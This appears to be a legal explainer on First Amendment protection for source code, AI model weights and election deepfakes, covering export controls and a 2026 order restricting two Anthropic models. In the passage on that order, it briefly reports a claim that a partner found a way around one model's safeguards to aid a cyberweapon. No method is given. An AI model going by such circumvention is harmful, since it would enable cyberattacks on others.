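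Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use source code to explain ideas, but thought most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret, not to read the code. In his view, exporting it was normally conduct rather than speech, so Bernstein could not bring a facial challenge. Nelson would have sent the case back for Judge Patel to consider Bernstein's as-applied claims, on which she had not ruled. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but thought Nelson's view had some merit, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

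### How *Bernstein* ended

The 1999 opinion lasted less than five months, although lawyers and campaigners often cite it as if it were still law. In September, Hug (1999) withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* and announced that the court's judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel.

The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its controls on open-source encryption software, and in April 2000 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she ruled that he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue.

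The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, mistakenly writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. But he is right that the opinion has no legal force and that the slogan "code is speech" goes further than the opinion. On his reading, the opinion established only that something can be speech even though it is code.

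Courts may still find Fletcher's reasoning persuasive, and several have cited it, but *Bernstein* is not binding authority that requiring an export licence for software violates the First Amendment.

### *Junger*: source code as a musical score

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export his textbook but required a licence for the programs. In 1998 a trial judge in Ohio upheld the requirement, reasoning that most people who export encryption code are transferring a function and not communicating an idea.

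The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed in 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They chose intermediate scrutiny because they thought the code's function should affect how far the government may regulate it.

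The *Junger* court did not apply that test. The government had just changed its rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether either version was constitutional. *Junger* is therefore good authority that source code is speech, but not that requiring a licence to export it is unconstitutional.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling is also broader than the one in *Bernstein*, as Krause (2026) points out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Fletcher relied on evidence of how cryptographers used source code, while the Sixth Circuit thought it enough that programmers could use it to communicate. The law professor Orin Kerr objected that almost anything can communicate information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock, for example, may be to hand one over and let someone take it apart, and robbing a bank would be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.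 Kerr's examples show that the capacity to teach cannot be a sufficient test, but they weaken Junger's own case less because he had written his programs to teach.

### *Vartuli* and *Corley*: who receives the message

The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two nearby states, focused on who or what code communicates with. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers advertised that customers should follow the signals without second-guessing them. The commission, which regulates futures trading, wanted the sellers to register as trading advisers.

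The court held that the program's signals, as the sellers marketed them, were not speech because they were meant to work mechanically, without engaging the customer's mind or will. A person still had to place each trade, but the court compared the process to a command that triggers a machine. The ruling depended heavily on how the sellers told customers to use the program, so a newsletter offering the same trading advice for readers to weigh and reject would have had a much stronger claim to protection.

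A year later the same court decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Film companies encrypt DVDs to prevent copying. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program online that removed the encryption. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids supplying tools for breaking such protections. Corley argued that the First Amendment protected the program.

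According to Krause, the court separated three kinds of communication. A programmer who uses code to instruct a computer is not speaking in the constitutional sense. When a program communicates with an ordinary user, the First Amendment may apply, depending on whether the program conveys information to the user's mind. The court presumed that the First Amendment applies when one programmer communicates with another. It extended that presumption to both source code and object code because a skilled reader can learn something from either.

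Corley's program therefore counted as speech, but he lost. The statute applied to the program only because of its "capacity to instruct a computer to decrypt CSS", the system that scrambles DVDs. Because Congress was restricting what the program did, not the information it conveyed to readers, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting the program. The court reached this result even though a person had to start the program, reasoning that a mouse click does not turn a machine's operation into an exchange of ideas.

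*Corley* is a clearer model for legislators than the encryption cases. The government can accept that a program is speech and still win if it shows an important interest in stopping what the program does.

### Files for printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It first fought the State Department, which had treated its online files as exports under the same arms regulations that Karn and Bernstein challenged. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend those controls because it thought the risk to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss. The court did not decide the First Amendment question, which was still open when the parties later settled, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* recounts.

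New Jersey's attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue Defense Distributed, and in November the state made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected that argument. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that code can be speech but that courts cannot assume it, because "purely functional" code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment altogether. A court has to consider:

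- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- the purpose for which it operates;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score. She reasoned that every use of a score is expressive, but a programmer can write code that only makes a machine perform a task. She preferred to compare code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which another court had treated as technical tools, more like a compass than a book.

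The company lost because it did not put enough facts in its complaint. It listed file types and said the files had technical, artistic and political value, but did not explain which ones could program a printer or what a reader could learn from them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those details, and it declined. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing a gun are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would be constitutional if they are, and a more detailed complaint could produce a different result.

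The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considered function too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code is speech and then considers function when it decides how much regulation to allow. Under Krause's approach, a court can end the case based on function before the government has to justify anything. The lawyers add that the files cannot print a gun by themselves, since a user needs software, hardware, materials and judgement.

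Blackman and Flores report that a Florida trial court adopted the Third Circuit's list of considerations two weeks after the ruling and denied temporary relief to a similar challenger. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that the state first waived its right to respond and that the Court then requested a response. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to take the case.

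### The rule the cases support

Together, the cases indicate that code can be speech, at least when people use it to communicate with one another. But courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts code because of what it makes a machine do, and the government has a fair chance of passing that test. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., took this approach in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). Although the government conceded that the code in question was speech, the court refused to suspend the copyright statute that Corley had challenged, because the statute targeted the act of breaking digital locks.

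The courts disagree about whether a challenger must first prove that the code is expressive, which matters most early in a lawsuit. In the Sixth Circuit, someone who publishes source code can make the government defend its law, while in the Third Circuit the same person may lose before the government has produced any evidence. Courts also disagree about object code. The Second Circuit presumed that it is speech when one programmer sends it to another, the Ninth Circuit panel left the question open, and the Third Circuit treated the form of the code as one of several considerations. That disagreement affects model weights, which are even harder for a person to read than object code.

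The judges also disagreed about licences, with Richey upholding a licence requirement under intermediate scrutiny and Patel and the Ninth Circuit panel striking down very similar requirements as prior restraints. Although the rulings against licences are only trial court decisions and a withdrawn opinion, they applied Supreme Court precedents on newspaper racks and film censorship that remain good law. A legislature that wants to control software would therefore be safer with a clear prohibition than with a licence that officials can refuse for almost any reason.

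The argument from function is also much weaker for plain language. The Ninth Circuit panel considered Bernstein's English instructions closer to the core of the First Amendment than his source code, although both described the same steps. The main exception is *Vartuli*, in which the sellers had told customers to follow the program without thinking.

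## Can the government stop a developer from publishing or exporting model weights?

Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the weights are numbers set during training rather than written by a person. Programmers can learn a method by reading source code, while anyone who opens a file of weights sees only a very long list of numbers. Developers of open-weight models publish that file for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model.

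No appeals court has decided whether model weights are speech. The question matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights once other people have copied them. A government that wants to stop dangerous weights from spreading therefore has to act before publication, when the First Amendment restricts it most.

### The case that weights only instruct a machine

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. His 2024 article prints the source code of a toy model beside an example of its weights. Someone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with special software. He accepts that the difference between speech and function is a matter of degree, and he would protect code when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. He thinks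 weights fall well short of that standard because people use them mainly to run the model.

He also says that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but the Second Circuit presumed in *Corley* that it is speech between programmers. A researcher in New York who sent weights to a colleague could try to rely on that presumption.

Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion by dividing a model into parts. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They think it probably also protects outputs, as the speech of the model's users. They would leave the weights unprotected. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts and fire exits remain functional.

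The weak point in Mark and Scher's argument is that these parts depend on one another. A law that denies someone the weights to run a model at home also denies them its outputs, which Mark and Scher would protect. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function, unlike a lift shaft's, is itself expressive.

### Three replies

One reply is that data can be speech even if it expresses nobody's opinion. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned data on what each doctor prescribed, which drug companies used to tailor their sales pitches. A Vermont law barred pharmacies from selling the data for marketing, and drug companies from using it that way, unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". A publisher of model weights could argue that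 they are speech for the same reason as prescription data, since they are numbers that record patterns in human writing.

In the printed-gun case, Krause read *Sorrell* narrowly. She called Kennedy's sentence dictum, meaning a remark not needed to decide the case. The Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the data was a mere commodity, and Vermont lost because it had set out to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its goals. On her reading, *Sorrell* would help a publisher of weights mainly if the government had singled out certain models or companies because it disliked their messages. Rozenshtein concedes that scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, may be protected even when few people can read it. But he argues that people use such data to describe the world, while they use weights chiefly to operate a machine.

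Researchers also publish weights to communicate with each other. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) told a federal agency that policy on open models might have to be tailored to satisfy the First Amendment. It compared open models to open-source software and listed benefits from published models such as BERT, Whisper and Llama 2. CDT and Mozilla also led a separate comment warning that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". A paper can report how a model performed, but other scientists need the weights to examine its internal workings or to retrain it and see what changes. The *Bernstein* panel gave a similar reason for protecting source code.

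Kerr's padlock objection is fair here too, because an expert can learn from almost any object they are given. The reply is therefore stronger for a university laboratory that releases a small model with a paper and training code than for a company that uploads a commercial product. Under Krause's approach, this kind of evidence about use could decide the case, but the publisher would have to include it in its complaint. Blackman and Flores object that, for an unfamiliar technology, this in effect requires an expert's technical account before the parties have gathered any evidence.

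The objection Rozenshtein has most trouble answering is based on users' rights. He agrees that a government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because the game consists of object code, and that a limit on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But he adds that most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. That was a reasonable answer in 2024, but in June 2026 an export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its users within hours. People who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it.

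Two other arguments would protect weights in fewer cases. Like Barthold, Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relies on *Moody*'s protection of editorial judgment. That argument fits rules on what a model may say better than rules on who may have a copy. Rozenshtein also accepts that someone might publish weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win by showing that its restriction serves an important interest unrelated to the protest and is no broader than necessary.

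### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

A court might uphold a restriction on weights without deciding whether they are speech. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). Congress had barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and upheld the law with no dissents.

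The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because one of the government's aims, stopping China from obtaining personal data on TikTok's 170 million American users, had nothing to do with what people posted. TikTok objected that no one had shown that China had used the app this way, but the Court gave substantial deference to the prediction that it might. The government also feared that China would secretly alter what users saw. The justices did not rely on that concern because it was about content, and they found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone.

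A rule on weights could follow the same pattern. A licence requirement for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power does not single out any subject or opinion. If its purpose is to stop a foreign army from using an American model to break into computer networks, the government can say its concern is what the model does. A court would probably defer to a well-supported prediction of such an attack, even if none had happened yet. A developer that could not publish its weights could still let the public use the model through its servers, much as TikTok could have continued under another owner.

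The comparison is weaker if officials say they fear that a model will teach people to make a pathogen. The harm would then come from what a reader learns, so the government would have trouble calling its aim unrelated to content. Mark and Scher suggest that the government could still win under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, an American group wanted to train two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution and international law. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving such groups "material support", although the ban restricted speech and the government had not shown that either organisation planned an imminent attack.

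But *Holder* covered only support given in coordination with a designated group, and the ruling did not extend to independent advocacy. Someone who posts weights publicly is not coordinating with anyone. The ruling shows that judges will take a predicted danger seriously, but it would be a stretch to read it as letting the government stop publication to the general public.

### A licence before release

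A licensing law would also have the problem of being a prior restraint. Mark and Scher defend such a law by relying on procedural safeguards, most of which come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman ran a cinema in Baltimore and showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure itself was unlawful.

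Mark and Scher offer the approval processes for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models for regulating AI. A new aircraft design needs a certificate before anyone may manufacture it, a drug goes through several stages of trials, and a reactor has needed permission both to be built and to operate. No court had to apply *Freedman* to these processes, because the products are not speech. If weights are speech, or if a court protects them for the sake of users, the usual features of product approval conflict with what *Freedman* requires of censors.

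| | Film licensing under *Freedman* | Approval of drugs and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The censor must prove that the film is unprotected | The manufacturer must prove that the product is safe |
| Time allowed | A brief period fixed in advance; the Court criticised a system in which a first court ruling had taken four months | About ten months is the target for a standard drug review, and a new aircraft design can take years |
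| Who goes to court | The censor, to keep the film off the screen | The manufacturer, to challenge a refusal |

The burden of proof is the hardest of these safeguards to reconcile with a safety licence. Mark and Scher describe a scheme in which companies would have to demonstrate safety before release, but their list of safeguards requires the government to justify a refusal. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe in every use, so the side with the burden would often lose.

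Later cases give legislators some help. In 1990 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas licensing scheme for sexually oriented businesses because it set no effective deadline. But three justices said that the city did not have to start the court case itself, since a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue. A large AI company has even more at stake, but a graduate student who wants to share a modified model may give up, which is the kind of self-censorship that *Freedman* was meant to prevent.

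In 2002 the Court also held that a content-neutral permit system, such as Chicago's for large events in its parks, does not need the *Freedman* procedures. Officials still need adequate standards, and a court must be able to review their decisions. A licence for weights would have the best chance of counting as content-neutral if it depended on the developer's security, or on whether the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests generally aim at dangerous conduct, including a model's pursuit of power, and that preventing bioweapon instructions is closer to banning conduct than to banning speech. They admit that a court might disagree, because the tests examine text.

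Mark and Scher propose that the regulator begin its review during training, which could spare developers a long wait afterward. That would help a large company with a planned release, but it would do little for people who adapt an open-weight model in an afternoon and want to post the result.

### Export controls on weights

Export law is the government's most developed tool for controlling private technical information. *Export Controls as Intellectual Property Regulation* (Bloomfield, 2026) traces more than a century of U.S. export controls meant to limit the security risks of inventions. According to Bloomfield, the government asserts a right to suppress information in patent applications and trade secrets, and intellectual property law helps by giving firms reasons to track and guard that information. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, calls such laws "intellectual antiproperty."

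The weights of a closed model resemble the trade secrets in this history because the company already keeps them confidential, but open weights do not, because the developer wants everyone to have them. The history also shows more about what the government has done than about what courts have approved. The encryption cases, for example, never produced a final appeals court ruling on the licence requirement.

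The first export rule on model weights avoided the hardest First Amendment case because it did not restrict publication. The Commerce Department published the rule on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, it created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It exempted published weights because, the department said, the benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the time. Export regulations had already excluded most published software and technology. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send unpublished weights in this category to a customer abroad, but not to publish them online.

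That is odd as a security measure, but it made the rule easier to defend, because stopping a private transfer of a trade secret interferes with much less public communication than stopping publication. No court tested the distinction, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### The 2026 order against Anthropic

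On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Anthropic gave officials an early look at its latest model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). But on June 12 the Commerce Department told the company by letter to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

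The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the technique exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Rozenshtein explains that the order could have targeted the weights, particular outputs or any use of the models, each with a different legal basis. Export law fits weights best, but these weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected mainly the company's foreign employees. It would have reached them through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's home country.

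Export controls may apply to a model's outputs because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the same point about existing rules. But a written explanation has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a file of weights.

A control on any use of the models had the weakest basis in export law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it does not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The department's best argument was that a rival could use distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number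 of another model's answers. But skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and the department had not controlled object code in the same way because of that possibility.

The order also had few of the protections that *Freedman* requires. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Rozenshtein calls it "standardless". Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules for judicial review of agency decisions, although courts can still hear constitutional claims. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. If a company could prove that officials had targeted it for its opinions, the order would be viewpoint discrimination, and the national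 security argument would probably not justify it.

Foreign users abroad could not have raised these objections, but Americans could have. *Deemed Export Rule and First Amendment* (2005), a legal blog post, raised the question of how far Americans have a constitutional right to share information with non-citizens. Universities were then resisting a proposal that would have made them keep foreign researchers in separate work areas. The 2026 order also raised a stronger claim, because it cut off American readers. EFF argued that free expression requires access to tools like these.

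An American customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued partly that the models and their outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from a different set of sanctions powers. A week later the government withdrew the order, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The withdrawal left little for a judge to suspend. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said neither model needed an export licence any longer.

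Bills in Congress would give officials clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. That would fill the main gap in the legal basis for the June order. A House proposal from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). Neither would do much about weights people have already downloaded. Even if Congress settles whether remote use is an export, a court would still have to decide whether the restriction violates users' right to receive information.

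### State "right to compute" laws

Some legislators want to protect developers and users whether or not weights count as speech. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, requires state and local governments to show that any restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The statute's definition of computational resources covers software and machine learning.

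This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it could apply where the First Amendment would require much less. Suppose Montana banned its residents from running certain open-weight models. If a federal court agreed with Rozenshtein and found no threat to users' rights, it might apply only rational basis review. A court applying the Montana statute would demand far stronger reasons. The statute lists some interests that count as compelling, including action against fraud and against people who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

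It is still an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or write an exception into a new AI law. It therefore probably constrains cities and state agencies more than the legislature. Its main rule also refers to owning and using computational resources, so it is somewhat unclear whether it protects a developer who wants to publish weights for others. Federal law overrides it in any conflict, so it could not have kept Fable 5 running in Montana in June 2026.

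## How have laws against election deepfakes fared in court?

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. Minnesota's law remains in force, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. All of these laws regulate distribution, by punishing people who share a deepfake or making platforms remove it, and do not restrict model weights or what a model can generate. The free speech question is simpler than in the disputes over weights, because posting a political video is plainly speech.

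Much of the litigation concerns one video. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody in the title, but Elon Musk shared it on X without that label, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded that manipulating a voice in such an advertisement should be illegal. On September 17, Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued the same day.

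### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 applied to "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or visual media that someone had digitally created or modified so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California sets out the main rules. Nobody could knowingly and with malice distribute such content in an election communication if it showed:

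- a candidate doing or saying something the candidate had not done or said, in a way reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects;
- an official, a ballot, a voting machine or a voting site, in a way reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome.

The ban began 120 days before any California election. It ended with the election for content about candidates and 60 days later for content about the other subjects.

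Anyone who received the content could sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Parody was lawful only with a label saying that the media had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text, so it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

### Why lies have some protection

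California defended AB 2839 as a ban on knowing falsehoods that cause harm. That defence depended on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court's main ruling on false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting by saying he had received the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law against false claims to military decorations.

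In *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Four justices in the majority refused to treat false statements as a general category of unprotected speech. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied a less demanding test but agreed that the law went too far. After the ruling, a state can still punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm, as in defamation, fraud or the impersonation of a government officer.

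Judge John Mendez, who heard Kohls's case in Sacramento, decided that AB 2839 reached well beyond those examples. It required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, not an actual victim as a fraud law would. It also covered damage to "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not cover, and let almost anyone sue instead of only the person depicted.

Alvarez lied about himself, but an election deepfake fabricates the words of another person, who has some claim to control their own voice and face. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made a similar argument in support of California, comparing AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness. But it conceded that AB 2839 was broader than those laws.

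### The rulings in *Kohls v. Bonta*

Mendez granted a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. He found AB 2839 content-based because it singled out speech about candidates, officials and voting, and made the legality of that speech depend on whether it was true. He therefore applied strict scrutiny.

Mendez issued his final ruling on August 29, 2025, in the same court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*. By then the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, had joined Kohls as plaintiffs. This time he also found viewpoint discrimination, because the law allowed deepfakes that flattered a candidate but not ones that damaged the candidate. The law also favoured some speakers. For example, candidates could post labelled deepfakes of themselves, and recipients could not claim damages from broadcasters.

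He accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. California had pointed to robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. But the state also had to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez named several that it had not shown to be inadequate:

- existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement;
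- fact-checking, including Community Notes, the system through which X's users attach corrections to posts;
- public education about AI, or a committee to counter deceptive election content;
- a narrower statute, limited to lies that cause a recognised harm or to checkable facts such as the date of an election.

Mendez also found the law too vague, because the same video can help or hurt a candidate depending on who watches it. A fake clip of a candidate promising open borders might please the candidate's supporters and alienate everyone else. When Mendez asked whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position, which hurt the state's case because that video had prompted the law.

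The parody label requirement failed because it forced satirists to include a message they did not want, at a size that drowned out their own. Mendez wrote that the label "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size requirement, but he replied that the rule would still require labels on jokes and not on serious forgeries. In 2024 he had suggested that a sufficiently narrow labelling rule might be valid, and he had left in force a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio, but in 2025 he rejected the whole statute.

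His final order is narrower than his reasoning. It bars California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs, but does not mention other speakers or the private recipients who can sue under the statute. Anyone else sued under it could cite the ruling, but another judge would not have to follow it.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. These platforms had to let users report materially deceptive election content, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the statute's definition, according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). Candidates and officials could ask a court to order a platform to comply.

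X and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655 under both the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services. Mendez ruled for them on Section 230 alone. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against the two companies and expressly leaves their other claims, including the First Amendment claim, undecided. Mendez's reasoning about AB 2839 suggests that AB 2655 would have been vulnerable under the First Amendment too.

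California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. According to X, the state argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, so it penalizes them for disobeying the law, not for a publishing decision. X answers that platforms would still have to judge whether each reported post was deceptive. It adds that if a duty simply "to follow the law" were enough to avoid Section 230, the section would never protect platforms in a case about a statute. The second point is hard to answer because a state could describe almost any rule for platforms this way.

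The plaintiffs also asked the Ninth Circuit to find AB 2655 unconstitutional, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers. The page still listed the case as open in August 2026. If the judges affirm on Section 230 alone, they will leave the constitutional question undecided.

Section 230 gives platforms less lasting protection than a constitutional ruling would, because Congress can amend it or pass its own takedown law. It also offers little to people like Kohls, because it protects services from liability for content made by others, and he made the video himself.

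### Minnesota: a law that no court has tested

Minnesota made sharing an election deepfake a crime in 2023. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew or should have known the item was a deepfake, lacked the consent of the person depicted, and meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. The original law applied for 90 days before an election. In 2024 the legislature extended it to the periods before party conventions and during absentee voting, and required candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

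Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled against both in February 2026 without deciding whether the law was constitutional. Colloton (2026) explained in *Kohls v. Ellison* that the statute covers only media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls had labelled his videos as parody, so the statute did not cover them and he had no standing to sue.

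Franson did have standing, because people who saw her post could have believed it. But she had voted for the law, and she waited sixteen months after it passed before asking for a preliminary injunction. The Eighth Circuit held that an unexplained delay can defeat a request for emergency relief even in a speech case. Franson can still seek a permanent injunction.

In California, the required parody label helped Kohls win because it would have spoiled his video, but in Minnesota, the label he had chosen himself kept him from challenging the law at all. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected in a petition for rehearing that the word "parody" appears in the video's title but not in the video itself, and that under the statute, only the video's realism matters.

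That objection has some force, since Musk's post showed how easily a video can lose its label. But the Eighth Circuit's reading also helps satirists, who can cite it if a prosecutor charges them over a labelled video. This protection is incomplete, because Minnesota's courts do not have to follow a federal court's interpretation of state law. The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing, and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar one brought by X, according to the institute's page on *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

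Standing has also been an obstacle in X's suit, *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the company's claim that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The law requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes with that intent, as its lawyer admitted in court.

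Provinzino's ruling is consistent with Mendez's. AB 2655 put duties directly on platforms, so X could easily show that it was a target. Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the Minnesota statute, and she left X's First Amendment claim open.

### Hawaii: a ban on creating a risk

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. The Babylon Bee challenged the law alongside Dawn O'Brien, who wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled".

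Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked Act 191 on January 30, 2026, three days before it was due to apply again. Her decision, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), follows much of Mendez's reasoning. She applied strict scrutiny because the law was content-based and its required disclaimer was compelled speech. Unlike Mendez, she did not find viewpoint discrimination in the text of the law, but she thought enforcement would probably discriminate anyway because candidates would not sue over deepfakes that helped them.

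Act 191 was even broader than AB 2839. The state's lawyer conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person. The law did not define "digital technology", so it could have reached a photograph with a minor edit. A speaker also had to guess both the risk that a post would change someone's vote and how an official would later judge that risk. Park found the law overbroad and vague for these reasons.

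Hawaii also failed to explain why its existing laws were inadequate. It already prohibited knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, and it conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would be defamation. Park's order stops the officials from enforcing the act against anyone, including people who did not sue.

These laws largely leave the technology itself unregulated. Act 191, for example, exempted the developers and providers of any technology used to create deceptive media. A company could sell a voice-cloning program, and a customer could use it at home to imitate the governor, without violating the act. Minnesota, by contrast, banned the tools used to make fake nude images in May 2026.

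### Whether counter-speech can cure a deepfake

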